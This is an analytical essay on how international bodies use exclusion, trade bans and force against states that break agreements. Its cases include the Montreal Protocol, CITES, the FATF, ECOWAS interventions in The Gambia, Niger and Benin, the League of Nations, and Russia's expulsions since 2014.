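| Products made with them, such as electronics | A study of whether a ban was feasible | Decided in 1993 that detection would cost too much |

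A state can avoid the ban without joining. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the current text of the trade rules, members may trade with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. The ban therefore punishes excessive production and use more than the refusal to sign. The rules also gave exporters a reason to encourage their customers to join, because from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its sales to non-members when calculating its own consumption.

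Members lost little by imposing the penalty, because they could buy the same chemicals from each other. Each new member also made the penalty more severe by leaving the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners.

### Why states joined

The protocol took effect in January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community as members. It had 163 parties by September 1997, and IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now counts 198.

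South Korea is the best example of a state that joined because of the trade ban. It produced 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. A year later, members decided that a ban on goods made with CFCs was impractical, so they never carried out the threat that South Korea had apparently responded to.

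India and China were less exposed because both had enormous home markets, and they said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. The import ban was already in force when members met in London in June 1990, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries had joined. At the meeting, members created a fund to cover the extra cost of compliance, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly. The OECD concludes that the money persuaded India and China to join, and that their membership made the trade ban threatening enough to bring in almost everyone else.

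Developing countries that joined did not have to make immediate cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons fell by 88 percent in the European Union but rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India. Their decision to join shows that the incentives brought them into the treaty, but it does not show that the threat of exclusion made them comply with difficult limits.

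*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements and finds a similar pattern. In its simplest model, each additional type of trade restriction in an agreement is associated with about 15 percent more accessions after the agreement takes effect. Provisions that encourage trade have no such association. The restrictions may not cause the additional accessions, because negotiators may include them in agreements that they already expect to grow. According to the paper, earlier researchers dispute whether the trade ban made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join.

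### Aid, substitutes or the trade ban?

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). Companies developed substitutes because they expected regulation to force customers to buy them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) refutes the popular explanation that industry already had cheap substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many of the substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The United States then taxed CFCs so heavily that many ozone-depleting chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax.

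The treaty therefore helped create the substitutes, but its members were lucky that the switch was much cheaper than industry had predicted. Rich countries also had strong reasons of their own to act. Dutch and American researchers estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without limits, but rise by at most about 10 percent under the rules agreed in 1992. American producers expected strict laws at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

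The result had several causes. Rich countries would probably have made large cuts without the trade ban, which mainly kept production from moving to non-members. Aid mattered most for India and China, while the ban mattered most for countries like South Korea that sold manufactured goods to members. In the earlier model's terms, the gain from cheating (*g*) was modest for most countries and shrank as substitutes improved. The protocol therefore doesn't show that a trade ban would deter a government with much to gain from cheating.

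### When Russia broke its limits

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's chemical plants, along with the obligation to stop making CFCs by 1 January 1996. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia had met its earlier targets only because its economy had collapsed. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned the other members about their difficulties in complying. Russia wanted up to five more years to comply, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control and should excuse its failure to comply.

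Members refused to extend the deadline. In December 1995 they decided that Russia could keep selling ozone-depleting chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided that those countries did not resell them. The decision implied that Russia could not sell them to other industrialised countries. Members also recommended conditional aid for Russia.

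Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting recorded the decision as a consensus. Under the meeting's practice, one dissenting state could not block a decision, so Russia lacked the veto it has in the Security Council. Several developing countries also wanted to bar Russia from their markets. They made the same chemicals, so they would have profited from imposing this penalty on a competitor, as some members do in Nordhaus's climate club.

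Excluding Russia completely would have been risky, because it supplied at least 20 countries in the region. A technical panel warned that if those countries lost their supplier, they might turn to the black market or to idle plants in Tajikistan, which had not joined the protocol. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use were already bought on the black market, and reports suggesting that many of these came from Russia.

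The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects, paid its aid to Russia in instalments, and Russia had to satisfy the treaty's compliance committee before receiving more. Russia was in breach in 1996, and UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* records that it also missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Russia stopped importing and exporting the main ozone-depleting chemicals in March 2000 and closed its CFC production on 20 December of that year.

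By then, donors had offered to compensate the plants' owners. Ten countries promised $19 million on top of $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the owners received the money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and that the World Bank planned to monitor the sites for another five years.

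The export limits had been in place for five years before the plants closed, and aid seems to have mattered more. Werksman had expected this, because the trade restrictions were loosely worded and the aid was substantial. Russia could legally have left the protocol, but it would then have lost valuable markets in developing countries, so the threat of full exclusion may have deterred it from leaving even though it did not deter the breach. Russia is also a poor test of how exclusion affects a determined violator, because it lacked the money to convert its industry and never rejected the treaty's aims.

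### Suspending the wildlife trade

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which regulates wildlife trade through permits, also uses exclusion against its own members. It had 185 parties in December 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). If a country persistently fails to enforce the rules, the treaty's standing committee usually asks it for a plan to fix this. TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance* explains that if the country misses the plan's goals, the committee can recommend that other members stop commercial trade with it in one or more protected species.

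Some early suspensions brought quick results. In April 1991 the committee recommended a ban on wildlife trade with Thailand, which passed a new wildlife law and regained its trade a year later. Italy faced a similar ban in 1992 and also tightened its controls. The United Arab Emirates, under suspension from 1985, left the convention instead. But members may trade with outsiders only if they supply documents comparable to CITES permits, so leaving did not remove the obstacle to trade. The country rejoined in 1990.

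Voigt and Scanlon count 31 suspensions in force, all of them against developing countries. This may be because poorer governments find it harder to write wildlife laws, check permits and file reports. It may also be easier to suspend a country that others can do without.

Cambodia's trade in long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use in research, supports the second explanation. Mongabay's *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025) reports that the secretariat urged members to suspend the trade because five of the country's six breeding facilities had reported implausibly many births. That suggested that dealers were passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. *CITES sides with industry*, by the campaign group Rise for Animals, says that the committee rejected a proposed suspension largely because countries that buy the monkeys opposed it. If that is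 right, even a poor country can escape exclusion when its customers depend on it.

### How banks enforce a blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot close bank accounts or stop payments, but banks respond to the lists by checking transactions with those countries more closely, and some stop doing business there because the checks cost too much or the risk seems too high. This falls between exclusion and economic sanctions, because the FATF did not create the international banking system but does affect who can use it cheaply.

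In 2000 and 2001 the FATF put 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist, and all of them were off it by October 2006. Under a later version of the system, the FATF has publicly identified more than 100 jurisdictions, and by 2024 it had removed more than 80 of them after they made reforms.

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) finds that listed countries were quicker than others to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Morse argues that a list is effective when banks trust the assessment and the country is competing for foreign capital. For example, the FATF listed Thailand in 2010 and strengthened its warning in 2012. Thailand passed the required laws in early 2013 and came off the list that June.

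*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that being placed on the FATF's gray list, the milder of its two, reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Because private banks impose much of this cost, a listed government cannot avoid it by winning over a few friendly states.

Delisting does not prove that a country is catching more criminals, because passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Iran and North Korea have also remained on the harshest list for over a decade. American and UN sanctions had already cut both off from most international banking, so they had little more to lose from being listed.

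### Chemical weapons and the Syrian vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, forbids members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. In 2000 the ban expanded to cover a second group, which includes chemicals with industrial uses. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, warning that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

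Membership grew from 87 states at the start to 193. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which see their security at stake, have stayed out for more than 25 years despite the trade ban, while many governments with less to lose have joined.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, within weeks of a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. The threat of force and pressure from Russia led Syria to join after years of restricted trade had failed to do so. Syria then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018.

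In April 2021, members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation that oversees the convention. They had never done this to a member before. The decision did not cut off Syria's access to chemicals, and Syria had little use for a vote in an organisation where it was already isolated. President Bashar al-Assad's government still had not given a full account of its weapons when rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

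### Why the WTO never expels anyone

The WTO controls reliable access to other countries' markets, which nearly every government wants. It could threaten to withdraw all of that access, but it has never expelled a member, and its rules provide no general procedure for expulsion. Instead, it relies on the injured country to retaliate, and the retaliation may not exceed the value of the damage.

The limit makes sense for an agreement in which governments exchange market access. If one government takes back part of what it promised, another can restore the balance by doing the same. Expelling a large economy would also hurt exporters in every member country. Even small penalties can be unattractive to the state imposing them. In 1952 the WTO's predecessor allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour in response to US restrictions on dairy products. The Dutch never did so,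 and the dairy restrictions stayed.

The legal scholars Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes gave a further reason in 2002. Governments can't foresee every domestic crisis, so they will promise more if they can occasionally break a promise and compensate for the damage. Under a threat of expulsion, they would either promise less from the start or keep following rules that harmed them far more than they helped others. John Jackson, a leading authority on trade law, rejected the idea that states may compensate others instead of complying with a ruling, because the WTO's rules make retaliation temporary and full compliance the preferred outcome.

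Retaliation can end a violation without deterring the next one, because it covers only future damage. If an illegal tariff is worth 5 a year to a government and the case takes three years, the government gains 15. It can then avoid any penalty by removing the tariff just before retaliation begins. President Bush did this with his steel tariffs, which lasted 21 months.

The United States has since made delay easier. It blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A government that lost a case could then appeal to a body unable to hear it, which stopped the process before it reached retaliation.

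### Conditions behind the successes

Exclusion worked best when it took away something the target needed and could not easily get elsewhere. South Korea needed its export markets, and Thailand needed foreign banks. Exclusion worked less well against India and China, which had large markets of their own, and against Syria, which lost a vote it did not need.

For the trade ban to deter a breach, other states also have to notice it, and secret production is harder to notice than a missing law. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. EIA (2025), an environmental group that investigates illegal trade, notes that reviews prompted by the discovery found several weaknesses in the protocol's institutions.

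The successful regimes also made it easy for violators to return to good standing. Thailand regained its wildlife trade and its standing with banks by passing laws. In 2009 Russia broke the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by exporting 70.2 tonnes of restricted chemicals to a country outside the relevant amendments. According to UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*, members took no further action because Russia had adopted rules to prevent a repeat. Such leniency makes it easier for states to admit and correct breaches, but it also weakens deterrence.

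There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most, and they often occur together. In most of the successes, governments could comply by changing a law, improving their paperwork or replacing a chemical, without giving up anything they considered essential to their survival.

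## Disputes in which one institution used both exclusion and force

The governments that gave way to trade bans could usually comply at little risk to themselves. A president who has lost an election, or a government that has sent its army into a neighbouring country, has more to give up. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, each used both exclusion and coercion in such disputes. Each institution's rules and most of its members stayed the same from one dispute to the next, which makes it easier to see what else affected the outcome.

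ECOWAS had fifteen members until 2025. Nigeria dominates it, with half of the region's people and 67 percent of its output (Obasi 2024, *What Turmoil in ECOWAS Means for Nigeria and Regional Stability*). The bloc began in 1975 as an economic organisation and later acquired unusual powers over its members' politics (Hartmann 2017, *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia*). Protocols of 1999 and 2001 allow its leaders to respond to the overthrow of a democratic government with measures ranging from suspension to sending troops.

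### The Gambia: an invasion stopped halfway

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a 1994 coup, lost the presidential election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded on television but rejected the result a week later. Four West African presidents flew in on 13 December and failed to change his mind. On 17 December ECOWAS put its standby force on alert and authorised it to intervene if Jammeh did not leave when his term ended in January.

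At that point the threat was a deterrent, since Jammeh still had a month to leave on time. He let the deadline pass. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Senegal, the UN Security Council expressed support for ECOWAS, and troops crossed the border. They halted almost at once so that the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania could make a last attempt to mediate, and on 21 January Jammeh agreed to go into exile. By then ECOWAS was using the threat to compel him rather than deter him, and it succeeded only after the invasion had visibly begun.

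Jammeh was in a very weak position. The Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion?* (2017) puts the intervention force at about 7,000 and the Gambian army at 800 to 1,000, including some 350 abroad on UN missions. Jammeh's army chief defected to Barrow. Senegal, which surrounds the country on land, had long resented Jammeh's support for rebels in its southern province of Casamance. He had no foreign patron, and his fellow presidents had little reason to protect him. Most had come to power by winning elections as opposition candidates, so they weren't setting a precedent that might be used against them.

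ECOWAS also made it easier for Jammeh to leave. He flew to Equatorial Guinea with most of his possessions and faced no trial there. Hartmann notes that, according to many observers, Jammeh had turned against the election result because a leading member of Barrow's coalition promised to prosecute him. If so, the offer of safe exile removed his main reason for refusing to leave. This fits the argument that a target gives in more readily when it expects to escape punishment afterwards.

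The Gambian case does not show that force works better than exclusion, although it is often cited as proof that force works. ECOWAS went from mediation to a military threat without first suspending The Gambia. The African Union announced on 13 January that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president from 19 January, which left hardly any time for isolation to affect him.

Two earlier disputes come closer to testing exclusion against force. Soldiers overthrew the president of Sierra Leone in May 1997, and a regional embargo failed to dislodge them. A Nigerian-led ECOWAS force drove them out in February 1998 and restored the president the next month, although the country's civil war continued for years. ECOWAS also suspended Côte d'Ivoire and threatened force after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his defeat in the 2010 election. But Gbagbo had a well-trained army and allies in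 Angola and South Africa, and Ghana refused to join an invasion. He also warned that West African immigrants in Côte d'Ivoire would be the first victims of an invasion. ECOWAS never sent troops. Ivorian forces loyal to the election's winner captured Gbagbo in April 2011, with French and UN military support.

### Niger: suspension, blockade and an empty threat

On 26 July 2023 the head of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tiani, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS responded within days with what Obasi calls the toughest penalties it had ever imposed on a member. It suspended Niger, and most of its members closed their borders with the country, stopped financial transactions and froze its assets. Nigeria cut off the electricity that met about 70 percent of Niger's needs. ECOWAS gave the coup leaders one week to restore Bazoum and said it might use force if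 they did not.

The closed borders were a form of exclusion, because free movement is one of the benefits that ECOWAS created. The electricity cut was an economic sanction, since Niger bought that power from Nigeria under a separate arrangement. All three instruments were in use at once, so it is impossible to say how any of them would have worked alone, but the combination failed. The Institute for Security Studies' *Transition in Niger* reports that the embargoes brought the economy to a virtual standstill, but when ECOWAS lifted them on 24 February 2024, Bazoum was still in detention and the new rulers had not set out a plan for returning to civilian rule.

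After the deadline passed, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to mobilise and said it had agreed on a date for a possible intervention, but no troops crossed the border. Niger covers more than a hundred times as much land as The Gambia. Burkina Faso and Mali, where soldiers had also recently taken power, promised to fight on Niger's side, so an invasion could have led to a regional war. In northern Nigeria, where many people have relatives and customers across the border, the sanctions were hurting livelihoods and people overwhelmingly opposed a war.

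The coup also had considerable popular support in Niger. *Ecowas' dilemma*, a 2024 policy note from the Nordic Africa Institute, attributes support for all three Sahelian coups mainly to the failure of civilian governments and their foreign partners to make progress against jihadist insurgents. France's vocal support for the threat helped the coup leaders present ECOWAS as a French tool.

In the earlier model's terms, the harm from an invasion (*H*) would have been severe, but the coup leaders could see that its probability (*q*) was low and falling. Weeks before the coup, President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria had promised that ECOWAS would not be "toothless". He later claimed he was holding back others who wanted to invade.

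### How the Sahel states made exclusion permanent

The threat of invasion contributed to three members leaving ECOWAS. In September 2023 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, saying it had "become a threat to its member states". ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions a month later and asked them to stay. They formed a confederation in July 2024 instead, and their withdrawal took effect on 29 January 2025.

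Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret the withdrawal as an attempt to save face after the suspensions. The withdrawal also ended whatever leverage the suspensions had given the remaining members. The threat of force probably made withdrawal more likely. Membership is worth less to a ruler whose country other members may invade, so the threat reduced the value of what ECOWAS was withholding.

Leaving also harmed the three countries less than it might have. They stayed in the separate monetary union that issues their currency, and ECOWAS told its members to keep recognising the three countries' passports and trading with them on the old terms until further notice. Russia had become the three governments' preferred security partner. The other ECOWAS members had their own reasons to be lenient, because they needed the three states' cooperation against the insurgents and did not want to lose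 the trade.

ActuNiger's *Cedeao-AES : les conditions des négociations se dessinent* (2026) reports that ECOWAS's July 2026 summit urged members not to sign separate agreements with the Sahel states. Benin had already begun making its own arrangements. *Reaching out to the juntas, Wadagni redraws regional ties*, in Africa Confidential, describes how its new president, Romuald Wadagni, negotiated the reopening of the border with Niger in June, less than a month after taking office. Benin stood to gain from the trade whatever the other members did, so ECOWAS faced the familiar problem that exclusion can hurt the states imposing it.

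Ministers from the two blocs held their first formal talks in Dakar in October 2026 and agreed to set up joint working groups. The three countries' ministers had ruled out rejoining before the meeting and resolved to negotiate as equals, according to L'Aube's *AES-CEDEAO : La confédération verrouille sa doctrine avant Dakar* (2026). Olugbode (2026), in *West Africa*, found nothing in the communiqué from the talks to suggest that the three countries would return. More than three years after the coup in Niger, ECOWAS was discussing how to cooperate with a military government it had earlier discussed removing.

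### Benin and Guinea-Bissau: two coups in two weeks

On 7 December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. But Talon was still free, and much of the army remained loyal. He asked Nigeria first for air support and then for ground troops. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers' positions to try to destroy armoured vehicles in a barracks in a crowded district before anyone could drive them out. By evening the coup had failed, although its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, escaped.

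Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone also contributed troops to the ECOWAS force. France supplied surveillance and logistical support, and RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) cites a report that President Macron pleaded with Tinubu to act. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the operation the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol. Nigeria's parliament approved the deployment on 9 December, two days after it began.

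Talon was unpopular with some Beninese. New electoral rules had shut most of the opposition out of parliament, and a schoolteacher in Cotonou told African Business that the only viable opposition seemed to be in the army. The Sahelian officers had turned such discontent into organised support, but the mutineers in Benin had no time to do the same.

| | The Gambia, 2017 | Niger, 2023 | Benin, 2025 |
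|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A president who had lost an election | Officers who had taken control of the state | Mutineers who had not yet done so |
| Military strength | About 1,000 soldiers, some of them abroad | A much larger force, with defence pledges from Mali and Burkina Faso | Part of the army, with loyal troops opposing them |
| Popular support | Weak | Considerable | Discontent with the president, but no mass movement behind the coup |
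| Neighbours | United against the target | Divided | Four sent troops to help the government |
| Outside patrons | None | Russia, mainly after the crisis | None; France helped the government |
| ECOWAS's response | A deadline, then troops | Suspension, closed borders and a threat of force | Air strikes and troops |
| Result | The president left | The officers stayed in power | The coup failed within a day |

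The intervention in Benin was a successful defence, but the threat of intervention had failed to deter the mutineers. ECOWAS had had the legal power to intervene for a quarter of a century, but after Niger the mutineers had good reason to doubt that anyone would use it. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, thinks the intervention sent a warning to other plotters, which is likely, though nobody yet knows how many it has deterred.

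Less than two weeks earlier, on 26 November, the army had seized power in Guinea-Bissau, three days after an election and before the official results. ECOWAS suspended the country and sent mediators, but did not invade. Amani Africa's *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS's response* argues that this was the harder and more revealing case. The new rulers promised elections within about a year. On the first anniversary of the coup, they postponed the vote from December 2026 to November 2028, as ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports. ECOWAS expressed "deep concern", asked them to reconsider and offered to help with the preparations, according to Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension* (2026).

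Guinea-Bissau is small, poor and militarily weak, so size alone does not explain when ECOWAS uses force. The Gambia and Benin each had a president whom the other governments recognised and who was free to ask for help. In Guinea-Bissau the incumbent and his main opponent both claimed to have won the election, and the army had stopped the count that might have settled the dispute. The soldiers had also completed their takeover, and restoring a government that has already lost power is much harder than helping one that is still fighting.

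These cases give little evidence that a successful intervention deters later violations. The Nordic Africa Institute counts no undemocratic change of government in West Africa between October 2014 and August 2020. That calm began more than two years before the Gambian intervention, so the intervention cannot have caused it. After the calm ended, six military takeovers followed in three years, even though the officers responsible had all seen what happened to Jammeh.

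### The League's threats against small states

Article 16 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, obliged members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty. It also allowed the League's Council to recommend military action and to expel a member that had violated the Covenant. The League never sent an army to enforce the article, so its record is mostly useful for comparing economic threats, economic sanctions and expulsion.

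The League of Nations' threats worked twice in the 1920s. The first time was in November 1921, when Yugoslav troops were advancing in northern Albania. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked the League's Council to meet to consider sanctions under Article 16. Yugoslavia's currency fell, and its hopes of a loan in London were in danger. The great powers had meanwhile settled the disputed border, with some changes in Yugoslavia's favour, and Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw.

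In October 1925 Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a shooting at the border. The Council gave both governments 24 hours to order their soldiers back and 60 hours to complete the withdrawal. British officials considered a naval demonstration or a blockade in case Greece refused. Greece, which depended on imports by sea, complied and later paid Bulgaria £45,000 in compensation.

No powerful state was willing to defend either country's invasion, and Britain, France and Italy agreed on what they wanted. The violations were only days or weeks old, and the troops had not taken anything their governments considered vital. Greek leaders could reasonably complain of a double standard. Two years earlier, Italy had bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after gunmen killed an Italian general in Greece. The League imposed no penalty on Italy, and Greece had to pay compensation.

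### Italy and the Soviet Union

Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, on 3 October 1935. Within days the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and from 18 November about fifty states refused to lend to Italy, buy its goods, or sell it arms and certain raw materials. These were the first economic sanctions the League had imposed on a member.

The League of Nations' sanctions against Italy for invading Ethiopia left out oil, coal and steel. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler and feared that harsher measures would lead to war with Italy, so they also kept the Suez Canal open to ships supplying the Italian army. The United States and Germany were outside the League and continued to trade with Italy. In February 1936 a League committee estimated that an oil embargo would take about three and a half months to have its full effect if the United States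 joined in, but League members never imposed one. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May, less than six months after the sanctions began, and the League lifted them in July.

Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week. The committee's estimate makes that hard to believe, but an embargo imposed in November might have taken effect before the end of the campaign. Sanctions were draining Italy's gold reserves and would probably have done more damage in a second year. They failed partly because Italy completed the conquest before they could do enough damage.

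The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, and the League of Nations expelled it on 14 December. Exclusion has rarely been so quick or so complete, but it had no visible effect on the fighting. The League could no longer offer its members much protection, since Germany, Japan and Italy had all left and a European war was under way. The Soviet Union was also trading with Germany under an agreement signed that August, so the value of membership (*V*) to the Soviet Union must have been close to zero.

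Stalin eventually settled for about a tenth of Finland's territory in the peace of March 1940 and left the country independent. Finnish resistance had inflicted far heavier losses than he expected, and Britain and France were planning to send troops, although their expedition never sailed. Some mixture of the losses and the Allied plans probably influenced him more than the expulsion did.

### Strong targets and weak penalties

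In the League's cases, the small states gave way and the large ones did not. But the penalties also differed, so these cases do not show that penalties work only on small states. Yugoslavia and Greece faced the prospect of a united response by the great powers. Italy faced partial sanctions from governments that were anxious not to provoke it, and the Soviet Union lost a membership that was no longer useful to it. Nobody knows how Italy would have reacted to the closure of the Suez Canal and a full embargo in October 1935. Strength protects a state because it can withstand heavier penalties and because other governments are less willing to impose them.

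The same problem affects the comparison of Niger with The Gambia. ECOWAS was more united against Jammeh than against Niger's junta and much better able to defeat him, so he was an easier target and the threat against him was more credible. SWP's *The ECOWAS Counter-Terrorism Force* points out that the political will behind the intervention in Benin was missing after the coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Governments appear to choose force when they expect it to succeed easily, which should make its success rate higher than it would be if they used it in every dispute. Reserving force for the hardest disputes biases the rate in the opposite direction.

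Force sometimes succeeded where exclusion had failed. Sierra Leone is the clearest example, and Côte d'Ivoire is another if one counts the French and UN troops. In both, the target had armed opponents inside the country, and foreign troops were already there. I know of no case from either institution in which exclusion or a threat of force made a target yield when it had a loyal army, popular support and allies prepared to fight.

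### Can the threat of sanctions provoke conquest?

A threat may also change what a government does long before any dispute. The historian Nicholas Mulder argued in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that this happened between the world wars. Sanctions grew out of the Allied blockade of the First World War, which contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths from hunger and disease in central Europe. The League's founders hoped the memory of that blockade would make the threat of another enough to keep the peace. In Mulder's account, the threat restrained small states in the 1920s. But in the 1930s it gave Germany, Italy and Japan a reason to make themselves immune to blockade, first through stockpiles and synthetic materials and then by seizing land with the food, oil and metals they lacked.

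The sanctions on Italy are central to his argument. They were too weak to save Ethiopia but strong enough to alarm governments that might be sanctioned next. In the summer of 1936 Hitler ordered a Four-Year Plan to prepare the German economy for war, with heavy investment in synthetic fuel and rubber.

In the earlier model, a threat can undermine itself in this way. Suppose a government would gain 14 by breaking an agreement but expects to lose 14.4 from exclusion, so it complies. If it can spend 10 on substitutes that reduce the expected loss to 3.6, breaking the agreement brings a net 0.4. Once it has spent the money, any later violation that brings in more than 3.6 is worthwhile too.

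Several facts count against giving sanctions a large share of the blame. Hitler called for the conquest of land in eastern Europe in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, and Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, both before the League had imposed sanctions on anyone. German planners had lived through a blockade and would have expected another in any war with Britain, even without the League. The collapse of world trade in the Depression also pushed many countries towards self-sufficiency, including some that never attacked anybody. Fear of sanctions therefore explains the timing and direction of some conquests better than it explains the wish to conquer.

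Mulder's argument is most persuasive for Japan in 1941, although by then individual governments, not the League, were imposing the sanctions. Japan had been at war in China for four years and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off the oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan's reserves would last two years at most. Its leaders could withdraw from China or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while their navy still had fuel. They refused to withdraw and attacked in December.

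## Excluding a major power: Russia since 2014

Since 1945, organisations have mostly excluded states that were weaker than the members voting against them. Russia is the main exception. It has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council, and oil and gas that other countries want to buy. The theory that members rarely exclude a state they need would therefore predict lenient treatment, which Russia largely received until 2022.

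### From Crimea to expulsion

Russian soldiers seized Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, at the end of February 2014. Russia had belonged to the Group of Eight (G8), a club of leading industrial powers, since 1997 (Kommersant, *Трамп*, 2026) and was due to host its summit in Sochi. On 2 March the US secretary of state, John Kerry, warned that Russia could lose its place in the group. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, and six days later the other members stopped meeting with it.

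The Council of Europe, which runs the European Court of Human Rights, has an assembly of members of national parliaments. In April 2014 the assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote, and in January 2015 it renewed the penalty. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019), in *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe*, describe how Russia retaliated. From 2016 it sent no delegation, and in 2017 it withheld two thirds of its dues, which normally supplied about 11 percent of the ordinary budget.

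In June 2019 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly changed its rules and restored Russia's vote, although Russia still held Crimea. Bischoff (2022), in *Documents on Russia's Exclusion from Council Eur. & U.N.H.R.C*, cites a critic who called this "appeasement". The Council's secretary general had warned that ordinary Russians would suffer most if their country left.

By late 2021 Russia was massing troops near Ukraine's borders. President Biden told President Putin on 7 December that an invasion would bring strong economic measures, and the G7 foreign ministers promised "massive consequences and severe cost" a few days later. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

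The next day the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, suspended Russia's rights of representation. Only Russia and Armenia voted against. On 15 March Russia gave notice of withdrawal, effective 31 December, but the committee ended its membership the next day. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the committee had never used this power before. Greece, then under a military government, had left in 1969 before the other members could suspend it, and rejoined in 1974 after returning to democracy.

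Buscemi counts thirteen organisations that had expelled Russia, suspended it or cut their services to it by 20 June 2022. Western governments also imposed economic sanctions, which are distinct from exclusion. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut large Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment network and restricted exports to Russia.

| Body | Action against Russia | What followed |
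|---|---|---|
| G8 | Excluded in March 2014 | The other seven still meet without it |
| Council of Europe | Suspended and expelled in 2022 | Russia also left its anti-torture convention in November 2026 |
| UN Human Rights Council | Suspended in April 2022 | Russia left the same day and lost an election to return in 2023 |
| UN World Tourism Organization | Suspended in April 2022 | Russia had announced its departure shortly before the vote |
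| Council of the Baltic Sea States | Suspended in March 2022 | Russia left that May |
| Financial Action Task Force | Suspended in February 2023 | It had still not blacklisted Russia by late 2025 |
| G20 | None | The United States invited Putin to the 2026 summit in Miami |
| UN Security Council | None | Russia keeps its permanent seat and its veto |

### Did the prospect of exclusion deter Russia?

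The threat of exclusion did not deter Russia in 2014 or 2022. In 2014, Kerry warned of exclusion before Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia accepted that penalty. The 2022 invasion is a less direct test because the public warnings were mostly about economic sanctions and said little about memberships. After Crimea, though, Russia could expect to lose some memberships.

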